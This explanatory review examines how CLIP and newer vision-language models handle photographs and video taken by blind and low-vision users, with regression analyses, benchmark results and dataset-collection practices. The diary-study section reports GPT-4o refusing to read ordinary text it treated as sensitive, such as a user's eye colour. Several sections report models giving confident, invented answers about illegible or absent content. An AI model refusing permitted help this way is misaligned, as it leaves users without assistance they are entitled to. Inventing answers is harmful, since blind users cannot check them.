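The left-hand side is the log-odds, which can take any value while *p*ᵢ stays between 0 and 1. Each *b*ₖ is the effect of a flaw on pictures of ordinary objects, and *c* is the effect of showing a disability object instead. The interaction terms *g*ₖ let a flaw matter more or less for disability objects.

Log-odds are hard to interpret, because the same change means different things at different levels of accuracy. For example, a *b*ₖ of −0.5 lowers a probability of 50% to 38%, but a probability of 90% only to 85%. The researchers therefore report the average marginal effect, which is the slope of the probability averaged over all *n* pictures:

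$$
m_k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} b_k\,p_i(1-p_i).
$$

They ran the regression for each of the 25 versions of CLIP on 93,698 frames from ORBIT's clean videos and 6,764 VizWiz photographs. The table gives the averages over the versions, in percentage points. The framing figures are calculated from the separate results in the supplement.

| Flaw | ORBIT | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | −11 | −1 |
| Rotation or unusual viewpoint | −9 | −8 |
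| Obstruction (occlusion) | −9 | −14 |
| Lighting | −23 | −8 |
| Framing | +4 | −1 |

The lighting figure for VizWiz, −8 points, looks too large. In the supplement, Massiceti and colleagues list separate effects for pictures that are too bright and too dark, which average about −3 and −5 points. The −8 matches their sum, but few photographs have both flaws. The obstruction figure for VizWiz is based on only 142 photographs.

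Blur had a much larger effect in ORBIT than in VizWiz, where the effect was statistically significant at the 95% level for only 6 of the 25 versions of CLIP. The difference is probably because VizWiz-Classification leaves out many of the most blurred photographs. ORBIT needs no such filter, because the owners said what they were filming.

Bafghi and Gurari compared blurred and clean photographs directly on the same dataset, and models scored 6 points lower on the blurred ones. Some of the difference between 6 points and 1 may come from other flaws in the blurred photographs, though they also tested different models.

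Bad framing appeared to improve accuracy in ORBIT because people started their videos with the phone close to the object and then moved it away. The early frames often cut off part of the object, so they are labelled as badly framed, but they also show it large and near, which makes it easier to recognise. The regression had no variable for distance, so the benefit of being close showed up as an effect of framing. A regression can control only for measured variables, so a flaw that seems to improve accuracy is a good reason to look for an unmeasured one.

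The effects can be added to estimate what happens to, say, a partly hidden guide cane. The starting point is an ordinary object in a picture without flaws. Showing a disability object instead costs 29 points, and obstruction costs another 9. The interaction gives back 2:

$$
-29-9+2=-36.
$$

CLIP is therefore about 36 points less likely to recognise the partly hidden cane than the ordinary object in full view. The obstruction lowers the chance of recognising the cane by 7 points, slightly less than it does for an ordinary object. Massiceti and colleagues conclude that image flaws usually affect disability objects no more than others.

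That conclusion is weakly supported for obstruction, because the +2 is an average of results ranging from −15 to +31 points. The largest positive values come from versions with little training data. In the eight versions with the largest image encoders, the average interaction is close to zero.

Lighting was the exception, with an average interaction of about −16 points. By the same addition, accuracy on a badly lit cane would fall by 29 + 23 + 16 = 68 points, which is more than CLIP's 59% accuracy on ordinary objects in clean scenes. Marginal effects are average slopes, so adding several large ones can give impossible results. It is safer to add the coefficients in log-odds and then convert the total to a probability. The lighting interaction is also based on only 205 frames, many of which may come from the same videos.

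### Words

BLV people may describe an object by its material rather than its colour, such as "plastic cup" instead of "yellow mug". To test whether this affects CLIP, Massiceti and colleagues had three annotators label the colour and material of 208 ORBIT objects, then ran the 20-way task once with colours in the labels and once with materials. All 25 versions of CLIP were more accurate with colours, by 7.1 points on average. In clean scenes, the gap was 8.6 points for versions trained on fewer than 100 million pairs and 7.9 for those trained on over a billion, so more training data barely narrowed it.

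Captions on the web mention colours more often than materials, which could explain the result. Colours may also distinguish the objects better than materials do. If eight of the 20 objects are plastic, the word "plastic" doesn't help a model choose between those eight, even if it recognises plastic perfectly.

The researchers' other measurement avoids this problem because it compares several descriptions of the same object. In clean scenes, the average similarity between picture and text was 24.07 for the object's name alone and 25.20 with the colour added. Adding the correct material lowered it to 23.88. CLIP therefore does seem weaker on materials. In cluttered scenes, the material lowered the score by 0.89 and the colour by only 0.08.

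So an app's search for "my leather wallet" could fail where "my brown wallet" works. A developer can test this by keeping the pictures the same and changing one word at a time, preferably using descriptions from BLV users.

### Models built on CLIP

Many other models use CLIP as a component. *African or European Swallow?* (2024) tested three vision-language models (VLMs) on four-option multiple-choice questions. When a VLM's CLIP model chose the wrong answer, the VLM's accuracy fell close to 25%, the accuracy of random guessing.

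Massiceti and colleagues checked three models of other kinds on 180 ORBIT frames. The frames showed 20 objects: the five disability objects and five ordinary objects that CLIP recognised best, and the five of each that it recognised worst. This choice guarantees a mix of easy and hard cases, but the results do not estimate performance on disability objects in general. The ten disability objects also include two guide canes and two liquid level indicators.

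OWL-ViT draws a box around whatever object the user names. It found 6 of the 10 ordinary objects in all nine of their frames, but only 3 of the 10 disability objects. Its average confidence in correct boxes was 0.084 for ordinary objects and 0.016 for disability objects, while wrong boxes averaged 0.008 for both. Apps often hide boxes below a confidence threshold, and a threshold that removes most wrong boxes could also remove many correct ones around disability objects.

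CLIPSeg marks the pixels belonging to an object. Its confidence score inside the correct area was about half as high for disability objects as for ordinary ones (0.22 versus 0.43).

The largest difference was in DALL-E 2, an image generator from OpenAI. The researchers gave it two prompts per object and made four images from each prompt. It drew the right object in 74 of 80 images of ordinary objects, but in only 18 of 80 images of disability objects. None of its images showed a valid guide cane, electronic Braille device or liquid level indicator. It drew walking sticks instead of guide canes, and the prompt "Victor Reader Stream" produced books and rivers. The 18 correct images must therefore have shown mostly dog leads, dog waste and dictaphones, which are not really specialist equipment.

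These failures fit the idea that models built on CLIP inherit its weaknesses, but they don't prove it, because OWL-ViT and DALL-E 2 had further training on data that may also lack guide canes. A cleaner test would swap CLIP for another encoder and leave the rest of the training unchanged.

Image generators may still have this problem. Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, cite earlier evidence that these generators depict assistive technology inaccurately. They asked blind and low-vision people in the UK how pictures should show guide canes and Braille notetakers, and turned the answers into scoring criteria. They also found limits to having an AI model apply such criteria, which would be expected if the model's training data included few images of guide canes.

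### How much of the gap do these causes explain?

The regression allows a rough estimate. If a share *π*ₖ of the pictures has flaw *k*, and the flaw lowers accuracy by |*m*ₖ| points, removing all flaws would raise overall accuracy by about

$$
\sum_k \pi_k\,|m_k|.
$$

In ORBIT's clean videos, 32.5% of frames are blurred, 15.6% have viewpoint problems, 13.1% have an obstruction and 4.3% have bad lighting. Leaving out framing, because of its misleading sign, the sum is

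$$
0.325\times 11+0.156\times 9+0.131\times 9+0.043\times 23\approx 7\text{ points}.
$$

Disability objects add about 2 points, since those classed as exclusive to BLV people appear in 8% of the frames and accuracy is 29 points lower on them. For VizWiz, flaws, including framing, account for about 3 points, and disability objects add nothing because none of its labels is one. On average across the two datasets, these causes therefore explain about 6 of the 15 points. Flaws probably explain even less of the difference than estimated, because web pictures have some too. Clutter could explain more of it, but this estimate doesn't include clutter.

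Some of the rest may have nothing to do with who took the picture. ORBIT's labels include at least 13 kinds of remote control, such as "tv remote", "remote tv" and "virgin remote control". If a task draws 20 of the 486 objects at random, a given remote in it will appear alongside another remote more than a third of the time, and CLIP can lose a point for choosing the wrong one. Open Images has about 20,600 classes, including animals, vehicles and clothes, so 20 picked at random will usually be easier to tell apart than 20 household objects.

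Another difference could have the opposite effect. MS-COCO pictures often show several objects, so CLIP may be marked wrong for answering "person" when the label is "fork".

The 15-point gap therefore fairly describes how CLIP did on these four datasets, but it doesn't isolate the effect of having a BLV person take the picture. Measuring that effect would require BLV and sighted people to photograph the same objects with the same phones, and the model to choose from the same labels. An easier option is to label the flaws in a sample of web images and put all the pictures into one regression, with a variable for the dataset. The effect of that variable would be the part of the gap that flaws and objects don't explain.

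### Newer models

Nobody appears to have rerun the full test on newer encoders. The closest thing to a replication is *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users*, which tested seven VLMs, mostly from 2024, on ORBIT videos. The models named the objects in their own words, and a language model rated the answers. Accuracy was 52% to 70% on general objects and 21% to 44% on assistive ones. The gap for each model was 21 to 35 points, even though some questions gave a strong hint. For example, one model was asked what "assistive measuring device" a video showed and answered "Measuring cup" instead of liquid level indicator.

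Newer encoders are better overall. Yang and colleagues compared encoders inside small VLMs, and the best, a version of SigLIP 2, averaged 55.0 across their tests. OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 ranked 25th with 49.8. On questions about text in pictures, the SigLIP 2 model scored 47.8 and CLIP scored 32.6. The SigLIP 2 model received images 512 pixels wide, while CLIP's were 224 pixels wide. A SigLIP 2 model limited to 224 pixels scored 37.6, so much of the difference comes from resolution. When choosing a model to read tins, input size therefore matters as well as the encoder.

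A model can improve on average without improving on every cause. *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation* (2026) compared CLIP and SigLIP on street scenes with artificial darkness, motion blur and obstructions. SigLIP invented fewer objects than CLIP, but both models often failed to mention important objects that were present. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) changed words for objects, colours and numbers in captions. When the changes were large, one of OpenAI's CLIP models preferred the correct caption 96% of the time, compared with 76% for a small SigLIP model and 12% for a small SigLIP 2 model. The last score is far below chance, so it may be due to a fault in the test. The study did not test words for materials.

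In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) use a series of questions to separate the causes for models that answer in sentences. They first ask whether the picture shows a particular thing, such as a named species of moth, and then ask the same about three wrong alternatives. The model must answer all four questions correctly to count as recognising the thing. If it does but still gets a factual question about the thing wrong, they repeat that question with the name included. A correct answer this time means that the model had learned the fact but failed to connect it with the picture.

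Researchers study picture quality by damaging images with blur, noise, compression and lower resolution until the model stops recognising their contents. In a trial, matching the remedy to the predicted cause of failure raised accuracy by 31 to 39 points. The remedies included repairing the image, naming the object and supplying the missing fact.

Vo and colleagues artificially damaged pictures of celebrities, landmarks, logos, paintings, plants and animals. A tester can instead start with a BLV person's photograph and take a sharp, complete picture of the same object. If the model recognises a Braille notetaker only in the second picture, flaws in the first picture caused the failure. If it fails on both, the tester can replace the object's name with a description. If that also fails, the model probably needs examples of the object.

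## How vision-language models do on the photographs now

Garg and colleagues tested four vision-language models on 1,859 VizWiz photographs that blind and low-vision people had taken of food, medicine, cleaning supplies and other household goods. The best models of 2025 identified packaged products almost perfectly when the photographs were sharp and complete, but got at least a quarter of the products wrong when the photographs were flawed.

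Of the four models tested, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 matters most to users because Be My AI, Seeing AI and ChatGPT all ran on models of that class when the researchers chose it. The others were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and two models that anyone can download, Meta's Llama 3.2 90B and the Allen Institute for AI's Molmo 72B. Each model captioned every photograph once, using the same prompt, and the researchers checked all 7,436 captions by hand. A caption counted as correct only if it gave the right product, brand and variety and made no serious mistake. Calling a soda a "soft drink" was acceptable, but calling fried chicken "grilled chicken" was not.

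| Flaws in the photograph | Photographs | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| Any | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3% | 79.0% | 49.7% | 51.7% |
| Framing only | 250 | 83.6% | 76.4% | 55.6% | 49.6% |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% | 70.9% | 34.5% |
| Blur and framing | 242 | 71.1% | 67.8% | 36.4% | 35.5% |
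| Blur and rotation | 75 | 57.3% | 66.7% | 36.0% | 18.7% |
| Framing and rotation | 146 | 77.4% | 70.5% | 47.3% | 28.1% |
| All three | 132 | 63.6% | 65.2% | 27.3% | 15.9% |

The accuracy gap between photographs with and without flaws was about 24 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and Gemini, 42 for Llama and 51 for Molmo.

GPT-4.1 made 295 errors, 284 of them on flawed photographs. For these products, at least, the model had little difficulty with the things BLV people photograph, and nearly all of the remaining problem was picture quality. In contrast, the ImageNet classifiers that Bafghi and Gurari tested lost about 32 points even on VizWiz photographs labelled clean, so flaws explained only a small part of their gap.

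This doesn't extend to everything BLV people photograph. The products were mostly American brands with their names printed on the packet. The researchers left out clothes, screens, books and currency, and the set wasn't designed to cover the Braille devices and guide canes that CLIP often failed to recognise. The flawless group also excluded photographs with even mild distortions.

The 75% success rate on flawed photographs is higher than a user could expect, because the test left out photographs that most crowdworkers could not describe or whose product the researchers could not verify. Counting the unverified products as failures lowers the rate to 50%.

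Rotation on its own was the least harmful flaw for GPT-4.1, Gemini and Llama, but the most harmful for Molmo. Only 55 photographs had rotation as their only flaw, but the 95% intervals are far apart, at 78% to 95% for GPT-4.1 and 23% to 48% for Molmo. Rotation removes no information, so Molmo's errors on these photographs probably come from the model. A developer can check for this weakness by turning the photographs upright and rerunning the test.

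Rounded labels made surprisingly little difference. In flawed photographs, GPT-4.1 identified 77% of the products with rounded labels and 74% of those with neither a rounded label nor a large panel of text. BLV people find tins and bottles difficult to photograph, but much of the difficulty may be in finding the side with the name on it. The test excluded photographs that showed only the barcode, because the researchers could not identify the product from them.

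### When flaws occur together

About 59% of the flawed photographs had more than one flaw. To estimate how the flaws combine, Garg and colleagues used logistic regression, as Massiceti and colleagues had done for CLIP. For GPT-4.1, their results give

$$
\log\frac{p}{1-p}=4.11-2.78B-2.50F-2.01R+2.04BF+0.96BR+1.65FR-0.93BFR.
$$

Here *p* is the probability of a correct caption. *B* is 1 if the photograph is blurred, *F* is 1 if it is badly framed, and *R* is 1 if it is rotated; otherwise each is 0. A product such as *BF* is 1 only if both flaws are present. If the right-hand side equals *L*, *p* is 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᴸ).

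A photograph without these flaws has *L* = 4.11. Blur lowers this to 4.11 − 2.78 = 1.33. If the photograph is also badly framed, *L* is 4.11 − 2.78 − 2.50 + 2.04 = 0.87. The probabilities are therefore

$$
\frac{1}{1+e^{-4.11}}\approx 98\%,\qquad
\frac{1}{1+e^{-1.33}}\approx 79\%,\qquad
\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.87}}\approx 70\%.
$$

Without the interaction term of 2.04, the last figure would be 24%. Adding up the paper's separate effects of blur and framing therefore gives a far too pessimistic estimate.

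Garg and colleagues take this as a sign that further flaws matter less once a picture is bad enough. But much of the effect comes from the log-odds scale. An accuracy of 98% means odds of about 61 to 1, and 79% means odds of less than 4 to 1. This 19-point drop is thus a 94% cut in the odds, and a second cut of similar size in the odds would leave accuracy very low.

In percentage points, the combined effect of two flaws is much closer to the sum of their separate effects. Blur alone lowers the score by 19 points and bad framing alone by 15, which would leave 64% for photographs with both flaws, and the actual figure is 70%. For blur and rotation, the same sum gives 70%, but the model reached only 57%. The size of that difference is uncertain because it is based on about 75 photographs. Small print that is both blurred and sideways may be especially hard for a model to read.

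Comparing models by odds can also be misleading. Blur lowered GPT-4.1's success rate by 19 percentage points and Llama's by 37. But it lowered GPT-4.1's odds of success by 94% and Llama's by 84%, which makes GPT-4.1 look more sensitive to blur.

Because the regression has a term for every combination of the three flaws, its predictions reproduce the accuracy observed in each group. It helps show which differences could be due to chance, but it can't correct for how the photographs were chosen. A blurred and badly framed photograph stayed in the set only if someone could still identify the product, so its blur may be milder than the blur in a photograph with no other flaw. That would make combinations of flaws look less harmful than they are.

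### What the errors look like

One blurred photograph shows a white tin of Great Value light red kidney beans. GPT-4.1 identified it correctly. Gemini described a tin of Dole strawberries in syrup, Llama gave the right brand but called the contents tomato soup, and Molmo named a turkey chilli from a different brand. Each wrong answer fits a white tin with something red on the label. Gemini's caption also quoted the words "sliced red sweet strawberries" as if they were printed on the tin, so a person who can't see it has no reason to doubt the description.

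Another photograph shows a twelve-pack of Sprite Zero in a blue box, with the word "Sprite" outside the frame. GPT-4.1 called it Dr Pepper Zero, and the other three models called it Pepsi Zero. All four captions were right about the visible part, a blue pack of twelve sugar-free drinks.

The prompt may have encouraged such guesses, because it told the models to avoid vague language. "Twelve cans of a zero-sugar drink, brand not visible" would have been a better answer for the user, but it would also have counted as an error under the scoring rule. The 75% therefore doesn't show how often GPT-4.1 could have given a correct partial answer.

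A small change in a photograph can determine whether a model identifies the product in it. In one photograph of a box of Mucinex, a cough medicine, the box is blurred and lies on its side, and half of the first letter is outside the frame. All four models failed to identify it. In a second photograph, the camera had moved just enough to include the whole "M", and three of the four models identified the product, although the picture was still blurred and rotated.

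### Questions in daily use

Product captions test only one kind of request, whereas the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues covered whatever its 20 participants chose to photograph. The study's app used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model than GPT-4.1, and first described each photograph in a single sentence.

The researchers found nothing false in 91.8% of the first descriptions. The app did much worse on the 549 follow-up questions that could be answered from the photographs:

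| Response | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 311 | 56.6% |
| Incomplete, but nothing false | 35 | 6.4% |
| Partly wrong | 43 | 7.8% |
| Entirely wrong | 79 | 14.4% |
| Declined to answer | 59 | 10.8% |
| Ignored the question or had a technical failure | 22 | 4.0% |

The two kinds of wrong answer add up to 22.2%. The difference from the first descriptions is understandable, because a single sentence has room for only the most obvious things in a picture, while people tend to ask about details that the sentence left out.

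The app did worst on text. Of 156 questions about text or graphics, it answered 64 without a false statement and 54 with at least one, and it refused 28. So 46% of its answers contained something false. The errors included wrong cooking times and a medicine dose of 100 mg instead of 200 mg. For questions about visual features such as colour, 77% of responses were correct.

Many refusals had nothing to do with picture quality. The app declined to read text mostly when GPT-4o treated the content as sensitive, and it did so inconsistently. One participant could not find out their eye colour, while the app read another a whole letter containing details of his salary. When text was illegible, the app still tended to give a confident answer. A developer who counts refusals as a sign of caution would therefore be misled.

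Participants gave average ratings of 4.13 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.76 for trust. Most low ratings came when people could check the answer. One man asked whether there was blue mould on his cheese and the app reported none, but a friend nearby could see it. Someone alone might have rated the same answer highly, so satisfaction scores from blind and low-vision users are a poor measure of accuracy.

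The researchers grouped the answers by type of question, not by flaws in the photographs, so the error rates show how often users got wrong answers but not how many errors came from blur or framing. Questions about equally small print might also have led to many errors on sharp photographs taken by sighted people.

### True answers that do not help

When Garg and colleagues surveyed users, the most frequent complaint about product captions was that they were accurate but lacked critical information.

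To tell this apart from a failure to recognize what is in the photograph, a tester has to check both whether each answer matches the picture and whether it contains the detail the person wanted. "Strawberries" for a tin of kidney beans fails both checks. "A tin of beans" is true, but it fails the second check if the person is looking for kidney beans. Better images or a better image encoder might prevent the "strawberries" error, but they wouldn't help a model that can already read "kidney" and leaves it out of the answer.

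Garg and colleagues' accuracy figures count false and incomplete captions together. For a blurred box of Chewy Lemonhead & Friends, Llama's caption gave the brand as Lemon Head and left out that the sweets were chewy, which counted as one error. In the diary study, which separates the two categories, 122 answers contained something false and 35 were only incomplete. But the short first descriptions also left out a great deal, and one participant said that getting all the information was "like pulling teeth".

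Longer answers don't necessarily help blind users. *AI can describe a picture, but it still struggles to understand* (Mirchandani, 2026) reports that a University of Maryland study of Be My AI found they often received a long reply when they wanted one particular fact about the picture. A sighted reader can skim a long reply, but a screen reader user has to listen for the fact, which the reply may not include.

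*Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* found a similar lack of detail in captions of VizWiz photographs that show culturally specific things. For example, a model described a South Korean 500-won coin with a red-crowned crane as "an elegant coin featuring a bird in flight" with inscriptions of cultural significance, which is accurate but wouldn't help someone count change. The researchers read captions of these photographs from the two models that an automatic CLIP-based score had ranked highest, and found that about a third were accurate but generic in this way. The score had therefore not penalised the missing names.

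### Languages, Braille and things that are not there

The same study tested twelve downloadable models, mostly from 2024, on several other tasks. On VizWiz questions in English, nine of them scored between 40% and 76% on the usual exact-match measure. The only two above 70% were PaliGemma and MiniCPM-V 2.6, which were both trained on VizWiz questions.

The researchers then translated 500 of the questions and their answers into 34 languages. PaliGemma fell from 75.6% to 16.9%, partly because it often replied in English. The best model in this test, Qwen2-VL, fell from 61.9% to 44.9%. The photographs came from the same source as before, so a loss this large must come mainly from the language. Scoring may account for some of it, since a correct answer with a different word ending would not match the reference answer. A developer planning an app for Greek users can't rely on English scores, even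 if the photographs are similar.

Most of the models could not read Braille. The researchers turned English sentences into pictures of Braille and added distortions like those in photographs taken by blind and low-vision people. On a scale of 0 to 100 for how closely a transcription matches the original, Qwen2-VL scored 73.8 and the other seven models tested scored below 10. Further training on examples raised one of the seven, Llama 3.2, from 8.5 to about 85. The pictures were the same kind as before, so Llama's low score had come from too little training on Braille. The images were computer-made, though, and the raised dots of real Braille may hardly show up in a photograph without side lighting.

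Seven models answered 882 questions about 98 ORBIT videos. They scored 56% to 78% on questions about an object's colour, shape or number, and 46% to 64% on where things were. The most worrying results came from questions about things that weren't in the video, on which the models scored only 8% to 18%. One model answered "Amazon" when asked what was written on a parcel, though no such text was visible.

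LLaVA-Video had the highest score on the descriptive questions (78.2%) and the lowest on the unanswerable ones (7.7%). A developer who chose a model by its descriptive score alone would have picked the one most likely to invent an answer. Telling the models to admit uncertainty improved some slightly but made others decline questions they could have answered.

### Video recorded by blind people

Xiao and colleagues tested 16 models on 2,565 questions about 656 clips from EgoBlind, whose footage comes entirely from blind and visually impaired people. Each model received only the video up to the moment of the question, as it would in live use. GPT-4o mini scored the answers. The researchers had adjusted its instructions so that its scores would agree as closely as possible with those of three university students who had not worked on the dataset.

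| Type of question | People | GPT-4o | InternVL2.5-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a tool or appliance | 70.4% | 66.4% | 72.5% |
| Reading and identifying | 87.0% | 61.2% | 56.9% |
| Navigation | 83.1% | 52.6% | 47.4% |
| Safety | 91.9% | 58.8% | 54.1% |
| Social situations | 94.7% | 47.2% | 43.1% |
| Finding other help | 96.6% | 62.4% | 53.2% |
| All questions | 87.4% | 59.3% | 55.0% |

GPT-4o had the best overall score, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (56.0%) and InternVL2.5-26B, a downloadable model. Models matched people only on appliances, probably because general knowledge of how a stove works makes up for an unclear view of it. The safety score overstates how well models do, because many of the questions, such as whether it is safe to cross a street, have yes-or-no answers, and a model could get a good share right by guessing.

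GPT-4o may have had a small advantage because it drafted most of the questions and suggested answers to them. But people edited over two thirds of those answers, and most of the annotators for each question never saw the suggestion. Three older models with leading results on VizWiz scored only 38% to 48% on EgoBlind, so success on VizWiz photographs did not carry over to this footage.

The 28-point difference between GPT-4o and people doesn't measure distribution shift, because a model might also fall well short of humans on similar questions about footage by sighted people. Xiao and colleagues found that blind people's footage was more often tilted, unsteady, out of focus or off-centre than sighted people's, but they didn't measure how much each flaw reduced accuracy.

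Most of the difficulty is already present in still pictures. When GPT-4o got only the frame from the moment of the question, its accuracy fell from 59.3% to 58.2%. Accuracy on safety questions fell more, from 58.8% to 52.5%, presumably because a single frame doesn't show which way a car is moving.

In several cases, the models again failed to give the person what they needed. When one user asked where the bus stop was, every model answered that it was on the right-hand side of the road. The researchers count this answer as true but unhelpful, because the user needed to know that the stop was straight ahead. Another user asked how to get to the nearest bridge while already standing on it. None of the models pointed this out; some answered that they did not know, and others suggested walking straight on or taking a boat.

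The standard prompt told the models that they were helping a blind person. Replacing it with an ordinary prompt lowered the accuracy of three leading models by only 0.8 to 1.2 points, though GPT-4o's accuracy on navigation fell by 6 points.

Li and colleagues found similar errors in *PAVE* (November 2026), which tested twelve models on questions adapted from EgoBlind. In one clip, the tactile paving (a raised strip that blind people follow with a cane) turns right, but several models told the user to go straight ahead.

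All these questions come from the user, but a person who can't see a hazard won't know to ask about it. VIABench, which Liu and colleagues published in July 2026, therefore tests whether a model can warn the user without being asked. Blind and visually impaired people recorded 94% of its footage by length. Trained annotators acted out the rest, because few public recordings show someone following step-by-step guidance.

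Most VLMs reply only when asked a question, so Liu and colleagues turned the warning task into a multiple-choice question that applies to every frame, with one option meaning "give a warning now". They track the probability the model assigns to this option as the video plays, and a high enough probability triggers a warning. This takes a single pass through the video, whereas asking the model again at each frame would be very slow.

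The task is hard partly because silence is usually the right response. Suppose a model checks the view once a second and gives a false warning in 5% of checks. Over 222 seconds, the average length of a VIABench video, it would give about 11 false warnings, and a user might soon stop listening. Liu and colleagues found that current models fell short on assistance in general and had particular trouble with warnings.

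### How much the newest models may have changed this

The product test, the diary study and EgoBlind all used models that are now more than a year old. These tests predate OpenAI's GPT-6 family, Google's Gemini 4 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, so a developer can't use their figures to judge how large the gap is today. In June 2026, *Are We There Yet?* (2026) noted that comprehensive tests of such models in realistic assistive settings were still lacking.

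GPT-4.1 had only 1.5 points left to gain on the flawless product photographs, so any later model that does much better on the whole set must have a smaller gap between flawless and flawed photographs. That improvement may not extend to reading a dose correctly or reporting that the brand is outside the frame, and general benchmark scores don't reliably show whether it does.

Garg and colleagues published their labels for the product photographs, so testing a new model on them would not take long. A tester could run the model on 300 of the flawed photographs and check the captions by hand. If it got 270 right, the 95% interval would be 86% to 93%, clearly better than GPT-4.1's 75%. The tester should also include some of the photographs that the researchers dropped and count how often the model declines to name a product. Nobody can say for certain what those photographs show, so a confident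 brand name would be a warning sign even if it happened to be right.

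## Collecting photographs and video from blind people

Web corpora contain few photographs like those in VizWiz, so developers who want more must get them from blind and low-vision people. Researchers have used pictures that people sent to a working app and have asked people to film their belongings for a study. Be My Eyes has agreed to supply Microsoft and Meta with recordings of its video calls. The app pictures are the most realistic but the hardest to label. The study videos have more reliable labels, but participants followed instructions when filming. The call recordings may be the richest source, but outsiders can't examine them.

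### Photographs from a working app

People used the VizWiz app to get answers, and the dataset was a by-product. Gurari, Li and colleagues (2019) report in *VizWiz-Priv* that the app's terms included a warning that users' photographs might be "released as data sets" after identifying information was removed. Two thirds of the questions came from users who agreed to share them.

Gurari and colleagues replaced the recordings with transcripts because a voice can identify a speaker. They also re-saved every picture to remove hidden data, such as where the user had taken it. Crowdworkers then looked for faces, names, addresses and card numbers, which led to the removal of 4,626 questions. Two experts from the team checked the rest and removed another 2,693. Of these, 895 showed identifying details that the crowdworkers had missed, and 377 revealed a location. Local libraries keep lists of blind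 members, so someone could work out who took a picture of a local restaurant's menu by combining the two.

Another 7,477 recordings had no usable question. The team removed 14,796 of the shared questions in total (31%), about half of them to protect users or viewers.

VizWiz users chose what to photograph and how, so their pictures are good evidence of what people need. But researchers can't go back and ask a user what was outside the frame, so Garg and colleagues had to drop hundreds of flawed photographs from their product test. Theodorou, Massiceti and colleagues (2021) point out in *Disability-first Dataset Creation* that VizWiz also isn't suitable for methods that learn to recognise an object from several pictures of it.

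Users originally got answers from crowdworkers, image recognition software, social media and email. Gurari and colleagues collected new answers for the dataset, so the published answers don't show whether users got the help they needed.

### Videos made for a study

The ORBIT researchers wanted data for an app that could learn to recognise a person's own keys or guide cane from a few examples. They chose video because a person who can't check the image is more likely to capture the object in at least some frames of a video than in a single photograph. A 20-second clip at 30 frames per second has 600 frames.

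Theodorou and colleagues wrote filming instructions after a pilot with eight blind or low-vision people in their homes. For a "clean" video, the person put the object on an empty surface and kept one hand beside it as an anchor. They held the phone close to the object, started recording and slowly moved the phone back to shoulder height. Then they turned the object to show another side and repeated the movement. The app ticked every five seconds to help with timing. For a "clutter" video, they filmed the object among at least five other items.

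In the first phase, in Britain in 2020, each person was asked for 80 videos, eight of each of ten objects, which proved too many. Of the 48 people who contributed, two completed all ten objects and 17 completed none. Another 64 showed interest but never sent a video; 43 stopped after receiving the instructions and 21 after installing the app.

The researchers then used the data they had collected to test whether they could ask each person for fewer videos. A recogniser trained on one clean video per object was right 36.2% of the time on the test videos. Accuracy rose to 43.6% with two videos and 46.6% with four, but did not improve further with six (46.3%). Limiting training to five objects per person lowered accuracy from 46.3% to 41.2%, a loss the researchers accepted. In the second phase, which was open to people in several countries, they asked each person for five clean and two clutter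 videos of each of five objects, a total of 35 videos instead of 80. Anyone collecting a new dataset could run this kind of test after the first few dozen contributors.

The two phases together produced 4,733 videos from 97 people. The version that researchers use for testing has only 3,822 videos from 77 people, because Massiceti and colleagues left out objects with too few videos. They count these 77 people as 67 "users" because they merged twelve people who had filmed only one object each, either with one another or with other contributors, so that every user had at least three objects. A few of the 67 users are therefore several people with different homes and phones, which affects any calculation of how much results vary from person to person.

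The instructions made the videos less realistic because people had to know where their keys were to keep a hand beside them, while someone who needs the app may have lost them. On average, the object was in view for about 95% of each clutter video. In the first phase, people also made videos in which they panned across a scene, as they might in a real search. A recogniser scored 27.2% on these, compared with 46.3% on the other clutter videos, mainly because the object was out of view much of the time. Massiceti and colleagues dropped panning in the second phase to keep the instructions simple, then left all 504 panning videos out of the test version for consistency. ORBIT is therefore better for testing whether a model can identify which of a person's things is in view than whether it can help find one.

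The ORBIT researchers kept videos with blur, bad framing and hands in the way. They required only that the object be visible at some point, but they also asked people to refilm some videos shot in very low light, so badly lit frames may be rarer in ORBIT than in everyday use. The videos have no sound, so they contain no spoken questions.

### Filming in India

Most ORBIT contributors lived in Britain or Canada, and all used Apple devices. Over 90% of smartphone users in India have Android phones, which on average have poorer cameras. For *The ORBIT India Dataset* (Gesu India, Grayson and colleagues, 2026), 12 BLV people filmed 76 objects on their own Android phones in 2023. The 587 videos show objects rare or absent in ORBIT, such as steel drinking glasses, hair oil and a *belan* (rolling pin). They also show familiar objects in different places, such as toothbrushes by the kitchen sink,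 where some families keep them.

The app guided people with sounds and vibrations while they filmed, and later warned them when the light was poor. The researchers also asked for a new video if the object was out of view for more than half of the original. As a result, the object is completely out of view in only 1.1% of the frames. Participants also made their own adjustments. One laid down a mat because the app had trouble with tiled floors, and another used a whiteboard as a plain background. Such changes help teach an app what an object looks like, but they make the videos less like those from ordinary use. Another participant instead filmed in the dark, hoping the app would learn to cope with it.

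These 12 people don't represent blind people in India as a whole. Eleven came from the country's largest and most developed cities, and they had used smartphones for nine years on average. Participants needed a phone with about 700 MB of free storage and at least a year of regular screen reader use. India and colleagues suggest providing shared devices, such as public tablets, for people without a suitable phone, and letting people send videos by Bluetooth, which is free and often more reliable than the internet in rural areas. The researchers did not test whether the new videos improve a recogniser.

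### Recordings from Be My Eyes

Be My Eyes announced in July 2024 that it would offer its video data to developers of AI models. In October 2024, it named Microsoft as the first company to receive the data (Be My Eyes, 2024), and on 27 February 2026 it announced a similar agreement with Meta (Be My Eyes, 2026). Under both agreements, Be My Eyes provides video from its platform but no photographs or answers from Be My AI.

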